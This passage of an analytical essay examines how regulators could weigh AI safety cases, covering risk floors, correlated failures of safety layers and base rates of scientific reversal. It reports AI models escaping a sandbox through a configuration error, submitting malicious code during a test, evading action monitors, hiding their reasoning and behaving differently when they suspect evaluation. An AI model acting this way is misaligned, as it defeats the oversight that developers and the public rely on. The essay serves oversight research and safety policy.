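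The complaint is much stronger for AI, because nobody has a comparable set of cases showing how far risk estimates moved when the theories behind them failed. No data favour a factor of 3 over a factor of 10. The board could approve the invented developer's model at a factor of 3, which would put the risk at 0.03%, but would have to refuse it at a factor of 10, which would put the risk at 0.1%.

Multiplication is also the wrong correction for a failed theory. It makes sense when the error is likely to be proportional, for example if people are a few times more sensitive than rats. But if the scaling forecast is wrong, the developer's figure may have no bearing on the real risk. Suppose the developer had reported 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000. Multiplying that by 10 would give 1 in 100,000. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, 10% doubt and a 1% chance of harm if the argument is unsound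 would still give about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times higher.

A floor on claimed risk would work better. A regulator could reject any claim of a risk below 1 in 1,000 that depends on an untested theory, whatever the developer's calculations show. International guidance on nuclear software similarly suggests that nobody should claim fewer than about 1 failure in 10,000 demands for a single software-based system, however carefully engineers designed it. Regulators would still have to judge where to set the floor, but they could do so when no launch was imminent.

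### The FDA's draft for AI models

The US Food and Drug Administration has proposed fixing the procedure in advance but not the numbers. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It defines credibility as trust, established through evidence, in a model's performance for a "context of use", meaning the model's exact role in answering a particular question.

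The process has seven steps. The company states the question, defines the context of use and assesses the model's risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, and records the results and any departures from the plan. Finally, someone decides whether the model is adequate for the job.

The model's risk determines how much evidence the company needs. According to a summary by DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, this risk depends on how much the model influences the decision relative to other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision. A model that alone decides which trial patients can go home without monitoring would be high-risk if the drug could cause a life-threatening reaction. The detector in the invented case would also be high-risk, because the board has little other evidence about hidden goals and a mistake could be disastrous.

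This approach deals well with the problem of tested range, since a company can't establish a model's credibility for one job and then quietly use it for another. But the draft doesn't set a required accuracy for each level of risk, so pressure can still influence the final decision about what counts as adequate. The FDA encourages companies to talk to it early, so both sides can agree on standards before they see the results.

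Nearly two years later, the framework is still a draft and is not binding. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a software vendor's guide, still described it that way in October. The FDA published a separate set of guiding principles in January 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reported that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was leading the agency-wide work.

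### When a judge can't assess the science

PCAST's rule depends on neutral testers. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, asks what a judge should do when almost everyone who understands the science has a stake in it. The main example is the Large Hadron Collider, where all five members of the group that assessed the black hole risk belonged to the laboratory's own theory division.

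Johnson argues that ordinary risk assessment also fails here because the safety argument may depend on facts that the experiment is meant to discover, such as how many dimensions space has. And if the stated risk is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the argument will be far larger, as Ord and colleagues showed. AI developers are in a similar position, since they employ many of the people who understand their models best and often learn what a larger model can do only by training it.

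Johnson proposes that judges examine the people making an argument and the shape of the argument itself. They should look at whose careers depend on the result, what the organisation's norms are, and who has power within it. For example, a senior CERN scientist told a reporter that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. Judges should also trust a simple argument more than a complicated one, because a long chain of reasoning has more places where a hopeful researcher can choose the convenient assumption.

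They can also compare what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes "essentially nonexistent". But when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and that people must consider even unlikely events if the harm could be great enough. Similarly, if Google submitted an AI safety case that relied on a deception detector, a judge could compare it with the paper in which Smith and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, explain why such detectors are so hard to evaluate.

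These are good questions for helping a judge who can't follow the physics assess whether the experts are trustworthy, but they don't show whether the experts are right. Johnson accepts that a biased process doesn't make the collider dangerous. Randall could also reply that particle physics has a better record of prediction than finance, so different standards are reasonable. Johnson's method also doesn't settle how much risk is too much, so even a sceptical judge would have to decide that separately.

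### A gate for interpretability

PCAST's conditions translate fairly directly to a detector of hidden goals. Before a safety case could rely on the detector's silence, the rule might require:

1. A written procedure, including the level of signal that counts as an alarm, which the developer fixes before testing.
2. A collection of models whose goals the organisers know, some of them with hidden goals that researchers have planted. Their size and training must resemble those of the model up for release.
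3. Blind tests by at least two outside groups with no stake in the result.
4. A published upper limit on the miss rate, with inconclusive results reported separately.
5. An expiry date, so that approval lapses when a new model falls outside the tested range.

A false match is usually the worst error in court because it can send an innocent person to prison, but in a safety case that relies on a detector finding nothing, the worst error is a miss. If the detector catches the hidden goals in all of 10 test models, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the developer would need to test 59 models without a miss. The models would also have to be independent, because if they were 59 versions of one model, each with a slightly different planted goal, the detector might miss them all for the same reason.

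The second requirement is the hardest to meet, because of the labelling problem Smith and colleagues described. A gate like this would probably exclude detectors of hidden goals for now.

### Throwing away the only evidence

If the gate excludes the detector, the board may have almost no other evidence about hidden goals. PCAST heard a similar objection from people who worried that banning bite-mark evidence would make some defendants harder to convict. Prosecutors had a lot at stake because, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, the evidence PCAST wanted to keep out of court included complex DNA mixtures, bite marks, firearms, footwear and hair.

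PCAST replied that the solution to a lack of valid methods is to develop some, not to admit invalid ones. The history of DNA evidence supports this. Early DNA laboratories had no consistent way to decide whether two samples matched, and in 1989 a New York court refused to admit their results. Scientists then worked together on reliable procedures, and DNA analysis became the standard for judging other forensic methods. But PCAST thought bite-mark analysis had such poor prospects that it advised against spending much on developing it.

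A court also has a default, because the defendant goes free unless the remaining evidence proves guilt. A safety case has one too if everyone accepts that a model counts as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. In that case the gate only delays the release. But if the board will release one of two models this month regardless, ignoring the detector means choosing with less information, since even a weak detector might help identify the safer one.

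Courts exclude weak evidence partly because jurors tend to overrate it. A board with good technical advisers might correctly give little weight to the absence of an alarm from the detector, but a board under commercial pressure might overrate it.

A rule could take a middle course by borrowing PCAST's distinction between investigating a crime and prosecuting someone for it. Detectives can follow leads from exploratory methods that prosecutors shouldn't use at trial. Similarly, the rule could let a developer use an unproven detector to decide which models to examine more closely, but bar the developer's safety case from citing the fact that the detector didn't flag a model. The examinations would sometimes show whether the detector had been right, but they would reveal its misses only if the developer also examined models the detector hadn't flagged.

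## Combining several methods that are each partly trusted

A developer whose detector fails the gate could still run it alongside behaviour tests, monitoring and limits on what the model can reach, and argue that serious harm would need all of them to fail at once. Engineers call this defence in depth. In a nuclear power station, for example, sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a concrete building surrounds the vessel.

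Neel Nanda, one of the three researchers who described the labelling problem for deception detectors, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability deserves investment as one layer among several. Nanda does not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, with interpretability or anything else. But interpretability can provide information with different errors from those of behaviour tests, and it can improve those tests. A deception detector would have to be right almost every time if the whole safety case depended on it, but as one layer it only has to catch some of the models that the other layers miss.

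Developers already work this way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, staff use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The barrier failed, but the monitors caught the model, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. This is how layers should work, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because nobody would have recorded an escape that the monitors also missed.

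### Multiplying doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby call their rule for such cases the product of doubts. Suppose testing leaves 5% doubt about whether a program is free of unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code leaves 10%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Each added method multiplies the remaining doubt by another factor, so three methods that each leave 30% doubt would together leave 2.7%. But they must all support the same claim. In the invented case, the detector covers hidden goals and the scaling forecast covers weapons, so neither can reduce the doubt left by the other.

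Independence is a sideclaim, so 90% confidence in it reduces the 99.5% to about 89.5%. This looks odd because it is lower than the 95% from testing alone. The multiplication gives no credit if the sideclaim is false, and whether that is fair depends on how independence fails.

The methods might overlap, so that the analysis finds only faults that testing would have found. The second method then adds nothing but doesn't weaken the first, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the better method's 95% as the minimum. A 90% chance of independence and a 10% chance of complete overlap would give a combined confidence of about 99%. Alternatively, both methods might depend on something false, for example if the engineers ran both on an out-of-date copy of the program. Neither result would then count, and a 10% chance of this would reduce the combined confidence to about 89.5%.

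Combined confidence is more uncertain when the methods are weak. If two methods each earn 49% confidence, multiplying their doubts leaves 26% doubt, or 74% confidence. The true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if both methods resolve the same worries, to 98%, if they resolve entirely different ones. When nobody knows how the methods are related, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the different possibilities to see whether the decision changes.

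It does change in the invented case. Leave the scaling forecast aside, and suppose the developer backs up the detector with two other methods for finding hidden goals. Each leaves 30% doubt, and the argument fails only if all three do. At 2.7% doubt, the overall risk is about 0.04%, which is under the board's limit of 0.05%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that an assumption behind all three is false. With s for the doubt about the shared assumption and d for each method's own doubt:

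total doubt = s + (1 − s) × d₁ × d₂ × d₃

The total doubt is 12.4%, and the risk is about 0.13%. A hundred more methods that share the assumption would not bring the doubt below 10% or the risk below about 0.11%.

### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate people would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

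Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

A second program was still well worth having. The counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million tests and an average pair failed together on about 13, a more than fiftyfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 1,900-fold. The programmers were students working on one small problem, so we can't infer much about AI from these ratios. But the experiment does show that having different people write the programs is not enough to make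 their failures independent.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs that people write by deliberately different methods. For two methods A and B:

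P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the cases A is likely to miss overlap with the cases B is likely to miss. Suppose that 90% of models with hidden goals are easy to catch and 10% are hard. A method that misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones misses 10% overall. Two such methods would miss the same 1% of models if their misses were independent. If the same models are hard for both methods, and their misses are otherwise independent, both methods miss 6.8%.

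The covariance can also be negative. If the models that fool behaviour tests are unusually easy for a detector to catch, the two methods together will do better than multiplying the doubts about each would suggest. Nanda's argument for interpretability is strongest if this is true, and researchers could test whether it is.

### A second argument that lowers confidence

Littlewood and David Wright asked the same question about safety arguments in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007). One leg of their argument was statistical testing, and the other was a formal check that the program met its specification. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt by two-thirds.

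They also found that a second leg could come out entirely in favour of the system and still leave people less confident than the first leg alone. A good program would produce a long run of tests without a failure, but so would a faulty method of checking the answers. If the checking method came from the same specification as the program, a reason to doubt one is also a reason to doubt the other, and the formal check then counts for less.

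The same thing can happen with AI models. In this invented example, a board starts 70% confident that a model is safe and considers two tests.

| Kind of model | Starting probability | Chance of passing a standard audit | Chance of a perfect score on a long stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| Unsafe, and acts the same in tests | 27% | 5% | 5% |
| Unsafe, but behaves well in tests | 3% | 100% | 100% |

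The safe model gets a perfect score on the stress test only half the time because it sometimes makes minor slips. Passing the audit alone raises the board's confidence to 94%, and a perfect stress test score alone would raise it to 89%. With both results, confidence is 92%, lower than with the audit alone. The audit has already ruled out most of the models that misbehave openly, so the main remaining worry is a model that behaves well because it is in a test, and such a model is more likely than a safe one to get a perfect score.

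Littlewood and Wright did not say whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. The developer can guard against it by showing that the stress test catches unsafe models, including ones that try to avoid detection.

### When the model suspects a test

Most methods of checking an AI model rely on it behaving in tests as it does in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends.

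A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses a more direct measurement by Anthropic, which used interpretability tools to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a real choice. Anthropic found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. Some of the changes may be harmless. Until someone measures them, a reviewer has no good basis for setting the doubt about this assumption at 2% rather than 20%.

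A detector that reads the model's internal activity avoids only part of the problem. It doesn't rely on the model's outward behaviour when it runs, but researchers often train it on examples they labelled by watching models in tests. It also can't find hidden goals that play no part in the model's thinking during a test, though the developer could address this by running it while people use the model for real work. Limits on what a model can reach don't rely on the assumption, because they apply whatever the model's goals are, but they can fail for other reasons, such as a configuration error.

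Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on this. It claims that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Four weaker judgements support the claim:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
- Attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The training processes that Anthropic actually used make it "somewhat unlikely".
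- The alignment assessment makes it "unlikely".

Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the four doubts were independent, their probabilities would multiply to about 0.4%. If they overlapped completely, the combined probability would still be 20%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and "very unlikely" would poorly describe the upper part of that range.

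The report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than Anthropic believes. That would directly weaken the alignment assessment, and it would weaken the first two judgements to the extent that Anthropic relied on tests to decide whether those other models were misaligned. Only the judgement about the training processes looks fairly safe. The report also lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. This threatens a different combination, because experience with earlier and smaller models would then be a poor guide.

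In at least one case already, none of the methods used in a pre-release audit gave adequate warning. In July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during an AISI cybersecurity test. Anthropic later said that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment that severe.

### Layers that weaken together

Safety methods can share a weakness even if they rest on different assumptions, because one change in the models can undermine several of them. AISI found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. These models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. And when AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the recent ones more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. So monitoring reasoning and monitoring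 actions, which seem complementary, are both becoming less reliable as models become more capable.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. A developer that found that its methods rarely failed together on last year's model would therefore need to measure this again on a new one. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly, so a developer that adds a monitor to an interpretability detector is combining two immature methods.

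Developers also often use one AI model to monitor another. If both come from the same company, they may have similar training data and blind spots, like the students who misread the same part of a problem. A monitor from a rival company might fail on different cases, though the students at different universities still failed on some of the same cases.

### How to measure joint failure

The best evidence that methods fail independently would come from testing them on the same models and recording which ones each method misses. Researchers could plant hidden goals in 200 models and run every method on all of them, without telling the people running each method what the others had found. Suppose the behaviour audit misses 20 models and the detector misses 30. If the methods fail independently, the number of models missed by both should be about 20 × 30 / 200 = 3. If it is 12, the developer should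 use the measured joint miss rate of 6% in its safety case, not the 1.5% found by multiplying the two separate miss rates.

Each method's overall miss rate wouldn't show this, since the rates would be 10% and 15% either way. Researchers need to publish the results for each model, so that others can see which models were hard and look for what those models have in common.

Showing that a joint miss rate is small requires testing many models. Even if no model got past both methods, a test of 200 models would put the 95% upper limit on that rate at about 1.5%. To support the 0.5% in Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the researchers would need about 600 models without a joint miss. They would have to vary how they planted the goals, and include some models that recognise tests and behave differently in them. Without such models, the researchers could find perfect independence between the methods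 and still not know whether it holds for models that recognise tests, which is the assumption that matters most.

Real incidents can fill part of that gap, because the behaviour actually occurred. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. Developers could also log, for each incident, which layers should have caught it and whether each one did. For example, the log would show that the monitors caught the September escape after the barrier failed. With enough entries, outsiders could estimate how often one layer fails when another has failed, though the log would omit incidents that every layer missed.

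## How often young sciences have reversed themselves

The invented board can approve its model if doubt about the theories is below about 4%, but it doesn't yet have a good basis for estimating that doubt. The failure rate of past theories might provide one. If a fifth of comparable theories turned out to be wrong, 20% is a sensible starting point for a new one, and reviewers can raise or lower it based on what they know about that theory. Statisticians call this starting point a base rate. Its reliability depends on the comparison group, and researchers have counted failures in very different groups.

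### Treatments

Medicine has some of the best records of reversals, because researchers often test the same treatment more than once. In *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* (2005), John Ioannidis examined 49 clinical studies from 1990 to 2003, each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 reported that a treatment worked, and he compared them with later studies that were at least comparable in size and design. The later studies contradicted 7 of the 45 claims, found a weaker effect for another 7 and confirmed 20. The remaining 11 were largely unchallenged.

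Of the claims, 16% failed, or 21% of the 34 that somebody tested. Counting overstated effects as failures raises the figure to 41% of the tested claims. Later work contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 claims from studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random, compared with 9 of the 39 from randomised trials.

Da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, found a much better record for the following 15 years. Twenty of 24 findings held up, and on average the original studies did not overstate their effects. Researchers had become more likely to register their plans before a trial, which may have helped. But replication rates also vary by specialty. Da Costa and colleagues cite earlier counts in which later studies contradicted 37% of the tested findings in psychiatry and 55% in critical care.

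A treatment can also become standard before anyone tests it properly. National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. When researchers tested thigh-length stockings in a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore them and 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more side effects. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues identified 363 tests of established practices published over ten years in a leading medical journal. In 146 of them (40%), the practice did no better than a lesser treatment. In 138 (38%) it did better, and the rest were inconclusive.

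The 40% figure has not held up well as a general rate. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals in 1,644 trials of established practice, or 24%. Prasad worked on both studies, so the drop probably comes more from the choice of journals, years and trials than from a different definition of reversal. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology* found a rate of 64 in 495, or 13%, in cancer journals.

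### How long a conclusion lasts

In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) took the main conclusion from each of 474 papers on hepatitis and cirrhosis, going back to 1945, and showed these conclusions to six liver specialists without the dates, authors or methods. The specialists judged 60% still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. The half-life of a conclusion was 45 years. Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010) updated the study in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* and reported that 85% of conclusions survived for 20 years and 52% for 40.

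A developer could cite this as good news, since few conclusions failed while they were young. But the specialists were reporting what they believed, so a conclusion that nobody had re-examined could easily pass as true. And of the conclusions that survived their first 20 years, nearly 40% were gone after another 20. Surviving for a few years may show only that nobody has looked hard yet. (Only the older papers had been around for 40 years, so weaker research in the early decades may explain part of the later decline.)

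Poynard and colleagues expected conclusions from better-designed studies to last longer, but found no clear advantage. This is a problem for grading evidence by its methods, although Ioannidis found that randomised trials held up better. The direction of a result mattered more. Among conclusions from randomised trials, 68% of the negative ones survived for 50 years but only 14% of the positive ones did. The result "The detector found no hidden goals" depends on the positive claim that the detector's signal tracks hidden goals, even though it sounds negative.

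### Experiments that other teams repeated

The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were half as large on average. The share of significant repeats varied between journals and was highest, at 53%, for cognitive studies in *Psychological Science*, according to *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*.

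*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the results of a larger project, SCORE, which retested 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to education. About 49% of the papers held up. Another 40% showed no clear effect the second time, and 10% showed a significant effect that went against the original. In cancer biology, The New York Times (2026) reports that fewer than half of 50 experiments on animals and human cells held up when repeated.

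These figures don't exactly measure how many findings were false, because the second team can also make mistakes or change something that turns out to matter. The SCORE researchers also tried 13 ways of deciding whether a replication had succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the method.

A finding can hold up by most definitions and still be a problem for a safety case if the first study overstated the effect. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* covers 256 first reports of a link between a disease and some other factor, all of which later pooled analyses confirmed, but 59% had overstated the link by more than half, and 97 had more than doubled it. If a detector caught 90% of deceptive models in its first study and 45% in the next, many researchers would say that the result had replicated, but a board that had relied on the 90% would disagree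 because the detector missed 55% of deceptive models in the second study.

### A theory with thousands of studies behind it

Most of these counts concern single findings, but a whole line of research can fail. Depression runs partly in families, and early geneticists could afford to examine only a few genes, so they chose genes plausibly connected to the illness, such as one that helps transport serotonin in the brain. The first results were promising, but other teams could not repeat them consistently. Some researchers then proposed that the serotonin gene mattered mainly for people who had been through stressful events. The paper that made this idea famous had more than 8,000 citations by 2018, and the wider literature grew to thousands of studies.

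In 2019, geneticists used samples of between 62,000 and 443,000 people to test the 18 genes most often studied for links to depression. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants affected depression, with or without stress. As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* describes the current view that the risk is spread across many places in the genome, each with a very small effect.

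The older studies were far too small to detect effects like these. In a sample of 103 studies of genes and environment, the median study had 345 participants. Detecting even the strongest single variant from a recent large search would take about 34,000. Researchers also published selectively. Of the new findings, 96% were positive, compared with 27% of the attempts to repeat earlier ones. Like the bite-mark examiners, these scientists had built a large body of work on an assumption they had not securely tested.

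Early HIV research also produced unreliable findings, but the field improved quickly. Before potent drugs existed, 25 randomised trials reported that some treatment helped patients live longer. According to *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, several of those benefits no longer look credible. Effective treatments followed, so a failure rate from a field's first years can be badly out of date a decade later.

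### Physicists' margins of error

Experts can underestimate their own uncertainty, so the board can't replace a look at history by asking them how sure they are. Physicists have published measurements of constants with margins of error for over a century, which lets us check their confidence against later values. In 1941 Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4, and thought the figure had finally settled. The true value is about 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated margin.

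Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) that the ranges physicists gave for their measurements often missed the true value. A range that physicists are 98% sure of should miss 2% of the time. According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, the miss rate was 7% for 306 estimates of the properties of particles. In seven other sets of measurements it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

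*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) found the same problem in a much larger set of 41,000 measurements from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. For physical constants, 22% of the disagreements were more than twice the stated uncertainty, when about 5% should have been. Nearly 8% were more than five times the uncertainty, which should happen less than once in a million. Physicists would have had to make their ranges nearly four times as wide to cover 95% of the disagreements. Medical researchers judged their uncertainty no worse than physicists did.

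Sciences reverse themselves partly because people can't allow for a problem they haven't imagined. The LEP collider near Geneva ran for five years before anyone realised that local trains were affecting its measurements. Current was leaking from the railway through the collider's vacuum pipe and changing its magnetic field. The physicists had run many checks, but a check only reveals a problem if it changes the problem's cause.

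In the invented case, if the experts are 98% sure of the theories, the overall risk is about 0.03%, and the board approves the model. If the experts are wrong 14% of the time when they say 98%, the risk is about 0.15%, and the board refuses. The correction may not carry over exactly from physical constants to theories about hidden goals. But physicists had centuries of practice and could later check their figures against better measurements, so researchers in a field a few years old are unlikely to be better at judging their own errors.

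### Kelvin, Castle Bravo and Tacoma Narrows

The right precaution depends on what went wrong, which failure rates don't show. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from how fast it was losing heat, and eventually settled on 20 to 40 million years. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactive heat, which Kelvin's calculation left out, and call this a failure of theory.

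That explanation may be too kind to Kelvin. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter argued in 2007 that adding radioactive heat to the calculation would have changed the answer very little. The larger mistake was to assume that heat moves through the Earth only by conduction, when the hot rock inside it slowly circulates. John Perry, once Kelvin's assistant, made much the same criticism in 1895 and showed that the Earth could be billions of years old, but few people took it up. If England and colleagues are right, a good reviewer could have found the flaw with the physics of the time. An ordinary safety margin would not have helped, because Kelvin's answer was too low by a factor of more than 100.

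Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, produced an explosion of 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They were among the best physicists in the world, and they knew how much was at stake. They understood the nuclear physics well enough, but their model treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert, and it supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

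The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, relied on a theory that had worked well for heavier, stiffer bridges but did not suit theirs. The theory, which Leon Moisseiff had helped develop, describes how a suspension bridge bends under its load and a steady wind. It seemed to justify making the deck unusually shallow and narrow. But a deck that light can start to twist, and the twisting draws more energy from the wind. The bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, although its designers had allowed for a much stronger steady wind. Theodore Condron, a reviewing engineer, had noticed that the deck was far narrower for its length than those of earlier bridges. He recommended widening it but deferred to Moisseiff's reputation.

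The scaling forecast in the invented case is most like Tacoma Narrows. The formula might work well for every model the developer has built so far. The board needs someone like Condron, with the authority to insist.

### Projections that held up

Extrapolation sometimes works. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found 17 projections of global warming, made between 1970 and 2007, that they could compare with later temperatures. Ten of them matched. Several of the others were wrong mainly because the forecasters had misjudged future emissions and other influences on the climate. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected for this, 14 of the 17 matched.

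Early climate models were crude, and they forecast conditions that nobody had measured. But they relied on much older physics. Scientists had known since the 19th century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and had tested this in laboratories for decades. Climate modelling is therefore a good precedent for a young model based on a mature theory, but a poor one for a formula fitted to past results without knowing why it works.

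### Who chooses what to test

People remember the Tacoma Narrows collapse more readily than the thousands of bridges that stayed up. Systematic counts have a subtler selection problem. Doctors usually run a trial of an established treatment because somebody doubts it, and a leading journal may prefer a trial with a surprising result. Both would make 40% too high as an estimate of the reversal rate for all established treatments. The estimate could also be too low, because some treatments that don't work are never tested, since everyone is sure of them.

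The failure rate depends heavily on how many of the unchecked claims were wrong. Of Ioannidis's 45 claims, later studies contradicted 7 and left 11 largely unchallenged. The failure rate is 16% if all 11 were right and 40% if all were wrong. Da Costa and colleagues found a suitable replication for only 24 of the 89 studies they wanted to check. Four of the 24 failed, so the rate for all 89 could be between 4% and 78%. Seven of the 24 were early trials of cancer drugs. Companies tend to pay for a larger trial only if they still expect the drug to work, so successes are probably overrepresented in this group.

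SCORE did better by starting from a random sample of 3,900 papers. But its teams could repeat only the studies for which they had the money, skills and data, and they finished 164.

### Does past failure predict future failure?

The philosopher Larry Laudan applied this kind of reasoning to science as a whole in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He listed theories that were successful in their day but were about things that don't exist, including the crystal spheres thought to carry the planets, the fluid called caloric thought to be heat, and the ether thought to carry light. The list was his reply to the common view that a successful theory must be roughly true because its success would otherwise be a miracle. He thought that for every successful past theory that still seems to be about real things, one could find half a dozen that don't. That would be a failure rate of 86%,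 but he guessed the ratio rather than counting. Philosophers call the argument the pessimistic induction.

Defenders of science, known in this debate as realists, reply that only mature theories should count, especially those that have correctly predicted something new. That standard excludes the crystal spheres, but the ether is harder to dismiss. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light, which assumed an ether, implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Siméon Poisson thought this was absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Realists usually answer that Fresnel's equations produced the prediction, and that physicists kept the equations when they gave up the ether.

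The realist reply is probably good enough for a safety case, because a theory only has to be adequate for the job, as Newton's mechanics is for asteroids. So 86% is much too pessimistic as a measure of how often safety arguments fail. But the reply doesn't help a developer with a new theory, because realists defend mature theories by conceding that immature ones often fail.

Ludwig Fahrbach, in *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (2011), objects instead that Laudan's examples are too old. The amount of scientific work has doubled roughly every 15 to 20 years. If it doubles every 20 years, the work scientists did before 1930 is about 6% of what they had done by 2010. Scientists abandoned most of Laudan's theories during that first 6%, while today's best theories, such as evolution, have survived nearly all of the rest.

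K. Brad Wray points out that scientists in earlier periods could have made the same argument. A physicist who made it in 1890 would soon have had to deal with relativity and quantum mechanics. Doing research is also different from testing a theory, and no amount of research can rule out a rival theory that nobody has thought of.

The weight a theory deserves depends on how many of the studies behind it would have come out differently if it were false. The genes once linked to depression were studied heavily, yet the findings did not hold up. AI research has grown much faster than science as a whole, but that doesn't by itself make three years of it worth thirty in another field.

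### Which group does an AI safety theory belong to?

The table gives the main rates.

| Comparison group | What counts as failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Established practices, cancer journals | No better than a lesser treatment | 13% of 495 |
| Highly cited treatments, 2004–2018 | A later study disagreed | 17% of 24 |
| Climate projections, corrected for emissions and other influences | Did not match later warming | 18% of 17 |
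| Highly cited treatments, 1990–2003 | A later study contradicted the claim | 21% of 34 |
| Conclusions about liver disease | Specialists no longer believed it | 21% of 474 |
| Established practices, three general journals | No better than a lesser treatment | 24% of 1,644 |
| Established practices, one leading journal | No better than a lesser treatment | 40% of 363 |
| Social and behavioural papers | No significant effect in the same direction | 51% of 164 |
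| Psychology experiments | No significant effect | 64% of 100 |
| Best-known gene variants for depression | No clear link in large samples | 16 of 16 |

Excluding the depression genes, which people remember because they failed so completely, the reversal rates range from about 13% to 64%. Nobody has counted the reversals among theories used in safety cases.

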